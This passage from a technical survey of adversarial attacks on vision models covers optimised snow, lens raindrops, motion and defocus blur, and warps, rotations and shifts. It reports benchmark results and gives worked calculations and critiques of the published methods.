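V is the particle's visibility at a pixel, d is the particle's depth, D is the depth of the surface there, and β sets how sharp the transition is. With β = 30, a particle 0.1 behind the surface has a visibility of 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. At the same depth as the surface it has 50%, and 0.1 in front it has 95%. If the hidden particle moves forward by 0.01, its visibility rises from 4.7% to 6.3%, so the gradient indicates whether moving it forward would help the attack. For plain rendering, they set β to 250, which gives the same hidden particle a visibility of about one in 70 billion. This looks right but leaves almost no gradient, so they use the lower value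 when they need derivatives.

**Blending.** The renderer either adds a particle's light to the pixel or mixes the two. A white particle with 30% coverage turns a pixel of 0.4 into 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 by addition and into 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58 by mixing. The renderer uses addition for snow, rain and sparks, and mixing for fog, which consists of 60 very large, soft particles.

The attack then adjusts the offsets, colours and opacities to minimise

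loss = AEE(f′, 0) + Σₜ (1000/n) · Σⱼ ‖δₜⱼ‖² / dₜⱼ

where f′ is the flow that the model predicts for the snowy frames and n is the number of particles. AEE, the average endpoint error, is the mean distance in pixels between two sets of flow vectors. The target is zero, so the attack tries to make the model report that nothing in the scene is moving. The second term discourages large offsets. If every particle is at depth 1, shifting them all by 0.1 in the first frame adds 10 to the loss, as much as ten pixels of flow error. At depth 4 it adds only 2.5, because a distant particle has to move further for the same shift in the image. This is a penalty and not a fixed bound, so the attack has no ε for the offsets.

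### Which particle settings matter

In the 2022 experiments, nearly all of the attack's effect came from changing the flakes' positions. With random snow, the flow predicted by GMA, an accurate model from 2021, was on average 12.25 pixels from the zero target. Optimising only the flakes' opacity reduced this distance to 11.98, while optimising only the first offset reduced it to 5.76. With all settings optimised, increasing the number of flakes from 1,000 to 5,000 reduced the distance from 8.56 to 2.29. The snow transferred poorly to other models. For SpyNet, a small model from 2017, snow optimised against the other two models tested was no better than random snow at pushing the prediction towards zero.

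Appearance played a larger role in the 2023 experiments. For three of the six models, optimising only colour and opacity changed the output more than optimising everything together. The joint attack could have made the same changes, so the likely explanation is its learning rate, which was a hundred times smaller. The optimiser, Adam, moves each setting by roughly the learning rate at every step, so 750 steps of 0.00001 can move a colour setting by only about 0.0075. The paper's main snow and rain attacks use this small rate, so they change almost nothing except position. A version with separate rates for position and colour might well be stronger.

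### Results on optical flow

Schmalfuss and colleagues measure robustness by how much a model's output changes when they add weather to the frames. On 115 pairs of frames, optimised snow changed the output by an average of 7.22 pixels for FlowFormer, a transformer from 2022, and 21.37 pixels for FlowNet2, a model from 2017. Optimised rain had a similar effect (5.82 and 21.95 pixels).

The full Sintel training set is better for comparing adversarial snow with random snow and pixel noise, because the paper reports results for all three on it. The noise attack, PCFA, uses an L2 bound and was the strongest known attack on optical flow at the time. Results are in pixels, and lower values mean a more stable model.

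| Model | Random snow | Optimised snow | Pixel noise (PCFA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |

FlowFormer was the most affected by pixel noise but the least affected by snow. FlowNet2 was among the most stable under noise but did worst under snow. A researcher who tested only with noise would therefore pick the wrong one of these two for snowy video. The full ranking did not reverse, however. FlowNetCRobust, a model modified to resist attacks, came second to last in both tests, and SpyNet, the most stable under noise, was about level with GMA and RAFT under optimised snow.

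Schmalfuss and colleagues attribute the reversal to the level of detail in the predictions. FlowFormer, GMA and RAFT produce fine-grained flow maps in which single flakes appear as small round spots. These models detect small moving objects and confine the change to where they are. FlowNet2, FlowNetCRobust and SpyNet produce coarser maps and spread a flake's movement over the area around it. The explanation fits the example images, but the researchers didn't test it separately, for instance by measuring the change only at pixels without snow.

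The random snow results in the table support their explanation. The accurate models' output already changes least under random snow, and optimising the snow adds 3 to 6 pixels of change for every model. The new ranking therefore mostly reflects how the models handle small moving objects rather than how well they resist an attacker. Optimisation has a larger relative effect on the accurate models, roughly doubling the change in their output, compared with an increase of 40% to 60% for the other three.

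The measure counts some correct changes in a model's output as instability. Snowflakes move, so even a perfect model would change its output at the pixels they cover. Schmalfuss and colleagues (2022) point out that the renderer sets the motion of every flake, so it could produce the correct flow for a snowy scene. Comparing each prediction with that flow would separate real errors from correct detections.

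Optimised fog had much less effect. It changed the models' outputs by 0.73 to 3.37 pixels on the 115 pairs, less than random fog did on the full training set (3.24 to 5.87). The two sets of frames differ, so optimisation didn't necessarily make the fog milder, but the paper provides no evidence that it made the fog more harmful. Patchy haze succeeded almost every time against classifiers, but 60 large clouds give the attacker far less control over individual pixels.

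The researchers say that people can't distinguish the optimised snow from random snow, because the flakes barely change position. They base this on their own comparison of the images and didn't run a study with human raters. Optimising snow for the Sintel test set can take several days on one high-end graphics processor. Training on random snow takes much less computation and also made RAFT more resistant to optimised snow.

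### Raindrops on the lens

A raindrop on the lens stays in the same part of the picture while the scene moves behind it, so an attack that imitates such drops can use one pattern for many images. A drop also blurs what it covers, whereas a falling streak mainly brightens it.

The simplest method uses no optimisation. For *fakeWeather* (2022), Marchisio and colleagues studied photographs taken through wet and snowy lenses and used the common patterns to design one mask each for rain, snow and hail. They needed to know the size of the image but nothing about the model. The masks succeeded on 30% to 82.5% of attempts against three small networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 × 32 pixels. At that size, a few altered pixels can hide much of an object, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well the masks would work on images from a modern camera.

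Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *AdvRain*, position raindrops to fool the model. (Zhai and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated attack with rain streaks.) The drops are blurred circles that an attacker could print on a translucent sticker and place over the camera lens. The attack chooses their positions by random search, which doesn't need a differentiable renderer. To narrow the search, it first tries the areas of the image that contributed most to the classifier's decision, which it identifies with Grad-CAM.

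Random search was nearly useless for the eight attacks of Kaufmann and colleagues, but the search is much easier here because twenty drops have only 40 coordinates in total and each drop can blur a large part of an object. One sticker has to work for every image of a given class, though, so the attacker can't adapt the drops to each photograph.

Adding 20 drops lowered the accuracy of VGG-19, a convolutional network from 2014, by more than 45% on ImageNet. It lowered the accuracy of ResNet-34, a convolutional network from 2015, by more than 40% on Caltech-101, a smaller collection of photographs. Guesmi and colleagues also compared their drops with the *fakeWeather* masks at the same structural similarity, a measure of how closely the altered image resembles the original. The drops lowered accuracy by more than 61% for VGG-19 and more than 57% for ResNet-34, while the masks lowered it by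 37% and 40%.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, started from the observation that real raindrops can make a classifier fail. They trained a generative adversarial network to draw drops that look natural and fool the classifier. Like the fog attack of Machiraju and Balasubramanian, it pairs a generator with a discriminator, so it learns realism from photographs instead of relying on a formula. Liu and colleagues report that their images are statistically close to photographs of real raindrops, a match that neither of the other two lens attacks was designed to achieve.

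## How are motion blur and defocus blur turned into attacks?

Fog, snow and rain add light to an image, whereas blur only mixes the light already there. Each pixel of a blurred image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the sharp one, and the set of weights is called the blur kernel. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so blur doesn't make the image brighter or darker overall. Ordinary blur is a convolution, meaning it uses the same kernel at every pixel.

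Take a row of six pixels that crosses an edge: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. An even kernel with three weights gives a third each to the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour. The row becomes

0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1

An uneven kernel with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 turns the row into 0, 0, 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 instead. Reversing the weights gives 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 1. An attacker can therefore push the edge left or right by choosing the weights. None of these kernels changes the four outer pixels, because their neighbours are as bright as they are, so an attacker can use blur only where the image has edges or texture.

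If the whole row shares one kernel, the third pixel can't become brighter than the fourth. But if each pixel has its own, the third can use the first uneven kernel and the fourth the reversed one, which gives 0, 0, 0.7, 0.3, 1, 1. The row now has a bright spot next to a dark one, and it looks more like noise than blur.

Blur is easier to optimise than the position of a snowflake because a blurred pixel is a weighted average of nearby pixels, so its brightness changes in proportion to the weights. For example, moving 0.1 of the weight from a neighbour with brightness 0.2 to one with brightness 0.8 raises the blurred pixel's brightness by 0.06.

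### One kernel per pixel or one per object

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, built an attack of each kind under the name ABBA. The first gives every pixel its own kernel with up to 15 non-zero weights, for a total of more than a million weights in a 299 × 299-pixel image. A pixel's own weight must be the largest in its kernel, but this is a loose restriction because the largest of 15 weights can be as small as 1/15.

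The main version imitates an object that moves while the shutter is open.

1. A saliency detector, a network that finds the most prominent object in a photograph, separates the object from the background.
2. The renderer copies the object in small, equal steps along a straight line, as the rain attack does with its drops. The background gets its own direction and distance.
3. It adds up the copies, with one set of weights for every pixel of the object and another for the background.
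4. The attack follows the gradient to adjust the weights and both movements. It repeats this up to ten times and stops as soon as the classifier fails.

This leaves the attacker with at most 30 non-zero weights and four numbers for the movements. If the camera collects light steadily, each weight is the share of the exposure that the object spends at one position. Equal weights mean constant speed, and unequal weights mean the object slows down or speeds up. Weights that differ between pixels of the same solid object don't match any real movement.

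Guo and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on the same 1,000 competition images as the haze and rain attacks, then tested the resulting images on other classifiers. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 34.7 | 22.7 | 18.4 |
| Optimised movement, even weights | 36.4 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| ABBA, one kernel for the whole image | 62.4 | 29.8 | 28.8 |
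| ABBA, one kernel each for object and background | 65.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 |
| ABBA, one kernel per pixel | 89.2 | 65.5 | 65.8 |
| Pixel noise (TIDIM) | 98.5 | 75.2 | 69.2 |

Choosing the weights nearly doubles the success rate on Inception v3, from 36.4% to 65.6%. Moving the object and the background separately adds only about three percentage points over moving the whole image together, so a shaking camera would be almost as useful to an attacker as a moving object. On the other two classifiers, blur with even weights reaches about two thirds of ABBA's success rate. The evenly weighted blur still has an optimised direction and distance, and the comparison includes no motion blur with random settings, so it doesn't measure the full gain from optimisation.

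The shared kernels lower the attack's success rate by about 24 points on Inception v3 and more than 30 on the other two classifiers. But the resulting images look like photographs of something moving, while using one kernel per pixel leaves noise-like distortions. Longer kernels and larger movements can recover the lost strength, and they brought the shared version to 94.8% on Inception v3, but they also made the distortion easy to see. After looking at examples, Guo and colleagues chose 15 weights and a movement of up to 40% of the image's width and height. In a 299-pixel image, that allows a shift of about 120 pixels, which is large for a single exposure.

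They measured naturalness with BRISQUE, an automatic score that is lower for more natural images. On the attacked model, ABBA's score stayed low as its success rate rose, while the noise attacks' scores got worse. When they counted only images that fooled a different model, ABBA scored about the same as the two best noise attacks at low success rates and worse at high ones.

ABBA fooled four classifiers with defences against pixel noise on 31.0% to 48.7% of images, roughly the same as TIDIM (37.4% to 47.1%) and far more than MI-FGSM (6.9% to 20.5%). Plain Gaussian blur also beat MI-FGSM on all four, fooling them on 16.9% to 23.8% of images. The defences evidently offered little protection from blur in general, so ABBA's success against them is only partly due to its optimised weights.

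### What deblurring does to the attack

A defender could try to sharpen each image before classifying it. Guo and colleagues tested this with DeblurGANv2, a network that removes motion blur, then retrained it on images blurred by ABBA. The table shows the attacks' success rates on Inception v3 in per cent.

| Blur | No deblurring | Original DeblurGANv2 | Retrained DeblurGANv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 65.3 | 31.4 | 22.9 |
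| Optimised movement, even weights | 36.4 | 15.2 | 26.4 |

The original network more than halved the success rate of both attacks. On the other two classifiers, it was much less effective against ABBA than against evenly weighted blur, probably because its training images were also blurred with even weights.

Retraining the deblurring network on ABBA's images made it better at removing ABBA's blur but worse at removing ordinary motion blur. The success rate of evenly weighted blur rose from 15.2% to 26.4% on one classifier, and it also rose on the other two. Guo and colleagues present the retraining as a promising defence, which it is against ABBA itself, but the retrained network would be the worse choice for a camera whose images mostly contain ordinary motion blur.

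They also trained a classifier, Inception-ResNet v2, on ImageNet with 200,000 ABBA images added. Its error on the motion-blur images of ImageNet-C fell from 73.0% to 53.2%. This is a large improvement on blur that nobody had optimised, but the baseline classifier was trained only on clean images. Adding 200,000 randomly blurred images might have helped as much or more.

*Almost for Free* (2026) extends kernel sharing by optimising a single filter for a whole collection of images. Its objective balances the classifier's loss against the size of the filter's weights. The search therefore covers filters in general, and the result need not look like blur.

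### Blur that follows the movement in a video

ABBA simulates movement because it starts from a single photograph, but an attacker with a video can use the real movement in it. *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses that movement to attack object trackers, which are given a box around an object in the first frame and have to find the same object in every later frame.

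Their attack estimates how each pixel moves between two neighbouring frames, divides the movement into 16 steps, and renders 17 images along the way. Normal blur uses equal steps and averages the images with equal weights of 1/17. For a pixel that moves 8 pixels between the frames, each step is then half a pixel long. The attacker can vary the step lengths, provided they still add up to 8, and the weights of the images. Both can differ from pixel to pixel. The attack finds the background location that the tracker already scores highest and adjusts the blur to draw the tracker there.

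The table shows the precision of SiamRPN++, a 2019 tracker, on OTB100, a standard set of test videos. Precision measures how closely the centre of the predicted box matches the true centre, and higher is better.

| Blur | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 87.8 |
| Normal | 86.2 |
| Optimised steps only | 67.6 |
| Optimised weights only | 53.4 |
| Optimised steps and weights | 46.1 |

Normal blur lowered the tracker's score by 1.6 points and fully optimised blur lowered it by 41.7. Most of the extra drop came from tuning the weights, even though they hardly change. If the attack starts from equal weights of about 0.059, its ten steps of 0.0002 can move each weight by at most 0.002. Since the weights must still sum to one, this changes a pixel by at most about 4 brightness levels out of 255. That is a typical limit for pixel noise, and this part of the attack probably works in much the same way.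 Guo and colleagues note that tuning the weights leaves some artefacts in the frames.

The optimisation takes about 0.66 seconds per frame, which is too slow for live video. They therefore trained a network to predict the steps and weights in a single pass, which takes about 0.04 seconds and lowers precision to 55.3. They consider the network's blur more realistic because its training penalises uneven weights. However, its frames score slightly worse on BRISQUE, at 22.9, compared with 21.4 for the slower attack's frames and 20.2 for the originals. Frames from two noise attacks scored 24.8 and 33.6.

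Neither version transferred well. Blur optimised against SiamRPN++ lowered the precision of four other trackers by 0.2 to 12.3 points, and the noise attacks lowered it by only 0.2 to 3.4 points. Normal blur would be a better comparison than noise, but there are no results for it on these trackers.

A more recent attack lacks most of this freedom because it is designed to be realistic. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacks trackers that follow many objects at once, and one of its methods simulates a camera shaking back and forth. PGD adjusts the horizontal and vertical size of the shake and its phase, which determines the part of the swing that the exposure captures. A fourth setting controls the number of steps in the simulation. The paper limits the settings to ranges that earlier researchers had calibrated on real cameras, where sound waves can shake the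 image stabiliser.

This kind of shake also produces uneven weights naturally, because a camera that swings smoothly back and forth slows down near each end and spends two thirds of its time in the outer half of the swing. The attacker can influence the weights only by changing the swing, so all pixels get related kernels. The loss also differs from the one in the earlier tracking attack. It either fills the tracker's limited memory with false objects or corrupts what the tracker has stored about the real ones, so that an error in one frame carries over into the next.

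Some recent robustness tests still use blur without optimising the kernel. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blur as attacks, but controls their strength through preset values such as kernel size.

### Defocus and the depth map

Defocus blur depends on distance. A lens focuses light from one distance to a sharp point, and light from any other distance spreads into a disc, which photographers call the circle of confusion. Its radius is

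r = (A/2) · (f/D) · |D − P| / (P − f)

where A is the diameter of the aperture, f is the focal length, D is the distance to the object and P is the distance at which the lens is focused. With a 50 mm lens, a 25 mm aperture and the focus at 2 metres, an object at 2 metres is sharp. A point at 4 metres becomes a disc with a radius of 0.16 mm on the sensor, and a point at 8 metres becomes one of 0.24 mm. The disc acts as the blur kernel, so an attacker who can alter the distances can alter the kernel at every pixel.

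In *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021) create adversarial blur by altering the distances in a depth map. ("Bokeh" means a pleasantly blurred background in a photograph.) They trained a network called CoCNet on about 4,700 pairs of photographs, one taken with a narrow aperture and the other with a wide one. CoCNet receives a sharp image and a depth map and renders the blurred version. The attack uses 50 steps of PGD to change only the depth map.

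On the same set of competition images, ResNet-50 classified 92.3% of the sharp images correctly, 86.4% of those with natural bokeh and 4.6% of those with optimised bokeh. Optimised bokeh also reduced the accuracy of three other classifiers to below 10%. Two variants of the attack, one that smooths the changes to the depth map and one that changes only the background, worked about as well. The background variant transferred best, lowering the accuracy of classifiers it hadn't attacked by 8.5 to 18 points compared with natural bokeh.

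The basic attack changes each depth by at most 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 3 mm if the scale covered 10 metres. In the lens example, moving an object at 4 metres by 3 mm changes the radius of its disc by less than 0.1%. Such a small change in focus is unlikely to explain why a classifier's accuracy falls by more than 80 points. More likely, CoCNet, being a neural network, reacts strongly to tiny patterns in its input, and the attack exploits this. CoCNet hardly needs the depth map, since its renderings match real photographs almost as well without one (24.78 decibels, against 24.81 with one, on a standard measure of similarity). We therefore learn little from the attack about how classifiers cope with real changes in focus.

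### The Blur attack in ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann and colleagues include a simpler attack called Blur among the eleven extra attacks in their benchmark. They describe it as an approximation of motion blur. It makes one copy of the image with a Gaussian filter, which averages equally in all directions, and mixes this copy with the original:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·G(x)

Here G(x) is the blurred copy and m is the share of it that each pixel receives. The attack optimises m for every pixel over 40 steps and smooths it so neighbouring pixels have similar amounts of blur. The bound on the attack's settings is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6, and presumably caps m.

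The even kernel above blurs the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. With m capped at 0.3, the attacker can set the third pixel anywhere between 0 and 0.1, and the fourth anywhere between 0.9 and 1. The attacker can therefore soften the edge but can't push it to one side as the uneven kernels did. *BlurGuard* (2025) also optimises the strength of blur in different parts of an image, but combines this with pixel noise to protect photographs from editing by AI.

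Blur's main weakness as a model of motion is that it has no direction. When a camera moves sideways, the vertical edges of a lorry smear, while the horizontal edge of its roof stays sharp. The Gaussian filter softens both equally, so the attack looks more like a picture that is partly out of focus than like motion.

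## How do elastic warps, rotations and shifts work as attacks?

A warp moves the contents of an image without adding anything. Straight lines may bend and a wheel may become slightly oval, but a person can usually still tell what the picture shows. Some attacks choose a separate movement for every pixel, while others can only rotate or shift the whole image.

### Flow fields

A flow field gives every pixel of the new image a displacement, (Δu, Δv). The displacement points to the place in the original image from which the pixel takes its value. That place usually lies between pixels, so the renderer uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels in which closer ones count for more:

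x′(u, v) = Σ_q x(q) · (1 − |u + Δu − u_q|) · (1 − |v + Δv − v_q|)

The sum runs over the four pixels q around the point (u + Δu, v + Δv).

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour has a brightness of 0.6, a displacement of 0.25 pixels to the right, with no vertical displacement, gives a new value of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30. A displacement of 0.35 would give 0.34. The derivative is 0.4, the difference in brightness between the two pixels, and an attack can use it to adjust the displacement. If both pixels had a brightness of 0.2, the displacement would change nothing, so a warp, like blur, needs edges or texture to have an effect.

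For displacements of less than a pixel, this is the same calculation as a blur with a different kernel at every pixel, here with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Blur attacks that choose each pixel's kernel freely produce images that look noisy, and so would a warp that could move neighbouring pixels in unrelated directions. Most warp attacks therefore force neighbouring pixels to move together.

A smooth warp can change pixel values a great deal and still be hard to see. Moving the edge in the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 one pixel to the left gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The third pixel goes from black to white, a change about 64 times the medium L∞ bound in ImageNet-UA (4/255). If the edge runs the full height of a 224 × 224 greyscale image, 224 pixels change by 1, and the L2 norm of the change is √224, or about 15. Yet hardly anyone would notice if the side of a lorry moved one pixel to the left. Warp attacks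 therefore limit the displacements rather than the changes in brightness.

### The 2018 flow-field attack

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack that optimises the whole flow field. It picks a wrong label in advance and minimises

loss = L_adv + 0.05 · L_flow

L_adv is the gap between the highest score of any other label and the score of the chosen one, and it stops at zero once the chosen label wins. L_flow keeps the warp smooth:

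L_flow = Σ_p Σ_q √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²)

Here p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p. If one pixel moves half a pixel further than its four neighbours, L_flow rises by 4, because the sum counts each of the four pairs twice. This adds 0.2 to the total loss. If the whole image moves ten pixels to the left, L_flow stays at zero. The term therefore discourages tearing but doesn't limit how far pixels move, and the attack has no ε.

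The attack made networks assign a wrong label, chosen in advance, to 99.95% to 100% of images from MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.56% of images against a ResNet-32 and 98.84% against a larger network. The displacements were largest near edges, as the interpolation formula suggests.

For the human study, Xiao and colleagues warped photographs similar to those in ImageNet. Raters saw each original next to its warped version for two seconds and then chose the more realistic one. In 2,740 judgements, they chose the warped version 47.01% of the time, with a margin of 1.96 points. They would have chosen perfectly realistic images 50% of the time, so they could tell the two apart slightly better than by guessing. Xiao and colleagues didn't ask the raters what the images showed.

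Xiao and colleagues also tested networks adversarially trained on pixel noise, using three training methods. The table shows the range of success rates, in per cent, across networks and methods.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one-step noise) | 1.5–9.0 | 4.7–22.8 |
| C&W (optimised noise) | 0.9–4.6 | 7.6–21.4 |
| Flow field | 28.1–50.2 | 29.6–49.2 |

The defences worked better against noise than against warps, partly because the noise attacks had a fixed limit on how much they could change the image and the warps did not. It's unclear whether Xiao and colleagues optimised the warps against the defended networks or the original ones. The original ones seem more likely, because the noise attacks did much less damage on CIFAR-10 than Mądry and colleagues found when they attacked a defended network directly. If so, these are transfer results, and a direct attack would probably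 succeed more often.

A simpler defence averages each pixel with its eight neighbours before classification. This restored accuracy to 45–50% on warped CIFAR-10 images. When the attack included the averaging step in its calculations, its success rate returned to nearly 100%.

Later attacks vary what the flow field applies to. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) optimises a single field for many images, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) uses a flow field to shift an image's colours. *STBA* (2024) warps only the fine detail and estimates gradients from the model's outputs, so the attacker doesn't need its weights.

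### ADef and the smallest warp

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, look for the smallest warp that changes the label. Their method repeats four steps.

1. Compute the gap between the score of the correct label and that of a rival label.
2. For each pixel, compute how quickly a small displacement would close the gap. This is the product of the model's gradient at the pixel and the slope of the image there.
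3. Displace each pixel in proportion to that rate, by just enough in total to close the gap if the rates stayed constant.
4. Smooth the displacements with a Gaussian filter, rescale them so they still close the gap, and warp the image. Stop if the label has changed.

With two pixels, a gap of 0.5, and rates of 0.3 and 0.4 per pixel of displacement, the method moves them by 0.6 and 0.8 pixels, which closes the gap because 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. The rates change as the image moves, so the method has to repeat the steps.

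On ImageNet, Alaifari and colleagues' warping attack needed about four rounds. It fooled Inception-v3 on 98.9% of the images and ResNet-101 on 99.8%, counting only images each network had originally classified correctly. A warp counted as successful only if no point in the image moved more than 3 pixels, and the largest displacement in an image averaged 0.6 pixels. Although the movements were small, the largest change in brightness averaged about 50 levels out of 255.

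Smoothing the warps lowered the success rate against Inception-v3 from 99.1% to 86.7% with a filter of 4 pixels' standard deviation, and to 67.5% with one of 8 pixels. Part of the drop comes from the 3-pixel limit, which Alaifari and colleagues consider rather strict for smooth warps. But much of the attack's strength depends on fine adjustments to individual edges.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, gave the attacker only three numbers, an angle θ and a shift (δu, δv). With the centre of the image at (0, 0), a pixel at (u, v) moves to

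u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu
v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

The attack could rotate an image by up to 30° in either direction and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its size. This moves pixels much farther than a flow-field attack does. At 30°, a point 100 pixels from the centre moves about 52 pixels, and the picture is visibly tilted.

The angle and the two shifts are only three numbers, so an attacker can search them by brute force. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of each image. They compared this grid search with a random choice, the worst of ten random choices, and 200 steps of PGD. The table gives the accuracy of standard networks in per cent.

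| Rotation and shift | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random choice | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| PGD | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random choices | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Worst on the grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PGD did no better than a single random choice, but gradient search was far better than random search against the eight main effects in ImageNet-UA.

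Engstrom and colleagues explain the failure by plotting the loss against the angle and the shift. The plots have many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas too. In a made-up example, the loss rises to 0.4 at 6°, falls, and then reaches 3 at 24°. A gradient search that starts at 4° climbs to 6° and stops, while the grid, which tests every second degree, finds the peak at 24°. An attack that can adjust thousands of settings can usually find another setting that still raises the loss, but an attack with only the angle and two shifts to adjust has few ways off a low peak. The grid can also miss a bad angle between two of its points, and only certified bounds can rule that out.

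Rotating an image also pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves black gaps, which might have caused the errors. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues put every image on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on these images. The grid still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet, so losing the corners can't be the main cause.

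The researchers also trained networks to resist the attack, in an early comparison of random augmentation with training on bad cases. They trained one ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted images. For another, they drew ten such versions of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as standard training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

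| Training on ImageNet | Unaltered images | Random choice | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Random augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

Training on the worst of ten was better in every column, including the one for random rotations and shifts, where random augmentation should have had the advantage. It was also better in all three columns on CIFAR-10, though by much less on unaltered and randomly altered images. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) argues that the usual trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy is fundamentally different for rotations and shifts because of their mathematical structure. So these results may not carry over to fog or snow.

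Training on pixel noise raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid only from 2.8% to 6.0%, and on MNIST it lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. But Alaifari and colleagues found that the same kind of training made MNIST networks much harder to fool with their small warps, so whether it helps or harms seems to depend on the spatial attack.

### From three settings to 100,352

A free flow field for a 224 × 224 image has two numbers for each of its 50,176 pixels, or 100,352 in total, while a rotation and a shift together need three. Some attacks lie in between. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses six numbers, which also cover scaling and cropping. Klotski and Whirlpool, two of the extra attacks in ImageNet-UA, use more than six. Klotski cuts the image into blocks and shifts each one, and Whirlpool adds swirls and optimises their strength.

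The benchmark's main warp attack, Elastic, adapts the flow field of Xiao and colleagues to large images. In the 2020 version, Kang and colleagues replaced the smoothness penalty with a Gaussian filter. PGD adjusts a rough displacement field W, limiting each displacement to ε in either direction. The filter, which is 25 × 25 pixels with a standard deviation of about 3, then smooths W into the field V that warps the image.

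With this filter, raising one entry of W by 1 moves the corresponding pixel by about 0.02 pixels and its neighbours by nearly as much. To shift an edge by a whole pixel, the attack has to set a patch of entries around it to similar values. If patches about ten pixels wide move together, the image has about 500 of them, so the attack has roughly 1,000 independent settings rather than 100,352. The filter only averages displacements, so no pixel can move further than ε in either direction, a fixed bound that the 2018 version lacked. Kang and colleagues used bounds from 0.25 to 16 pixels. They found Elastic harder to optimise than their other attacks and gave it 30 steps during training instead of the usual ten, including when they trained jointly on Elastic and pixel noise.

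In the 2023 version, human raters correctly labelled 92.0% of the warped images, slightly less than for clean images. Kaufmann and colleagues also compared random and optimised warps on 1,000 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. It shows a range where they optimised the warp against each of three other models.

| Classifier | No warp | Random warp | Optimised against another model | Optimised against this model |
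|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 42.5–53.1 | 22.2 |
| ViT-small | 78.5 | 70.2 | 51.4–62.7 | 8.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1 | 75.2 | 64.7–69.0 | 23.2 |

Random warps lowered these models' scores by 7 to 12 points, while random snow in the same test had almost no effect. Optimised warps lowered scores less than optimised snow did, possibly because the filter has fewer settings that help the attacker.

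ViT-small, a vision transformer, was more accurate than ResNet-50 under random warps but much less accurate under warps optimised against it. Transformers in general don't seem to share this weakness. In the benchmark's main results, DINOv2 ViT-large, a large transformer pretrained on a huge collection of images, scored highest under Elastic, with 42.6%. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, a convolutional network, scored 42.5%, and ResNet-50 scored 4.4%. Size and training probably matter more than the type of network. Resistance to warps is also a poor guide to resistance to weather, since ConvNeXt-V2-huge scored only 0.7% under Snow.

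Few researchers seem to have tested warp attacks directly on newer vision transformers. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) reviews some recent attacks that warp, rotate or shuffle parts of the image while optimising pixel noise, so that the noise doesn't depend too closely on one model and transfers better to others. Because the spatial changes only help to find the noise, these attacks' success rates don't measure how well a model copes with warped images.

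### What a warp can stand for in the world

Rotations and shifts have the closest natural counterparts because, as Engstrom and colleagues point out, cameras tilt and objects are often off-centre. Other natural distortions match these attacks less closely.

Heat haze makes parts of a distant scene wobble because light bends as it passes through air of uneven temperature. A smooth flow field describes a single moment of this quite well, but it leaves out the blur that builds up during a longer exposure. Turbulent air also doesn't preferentially move the edges a classifier relies on.

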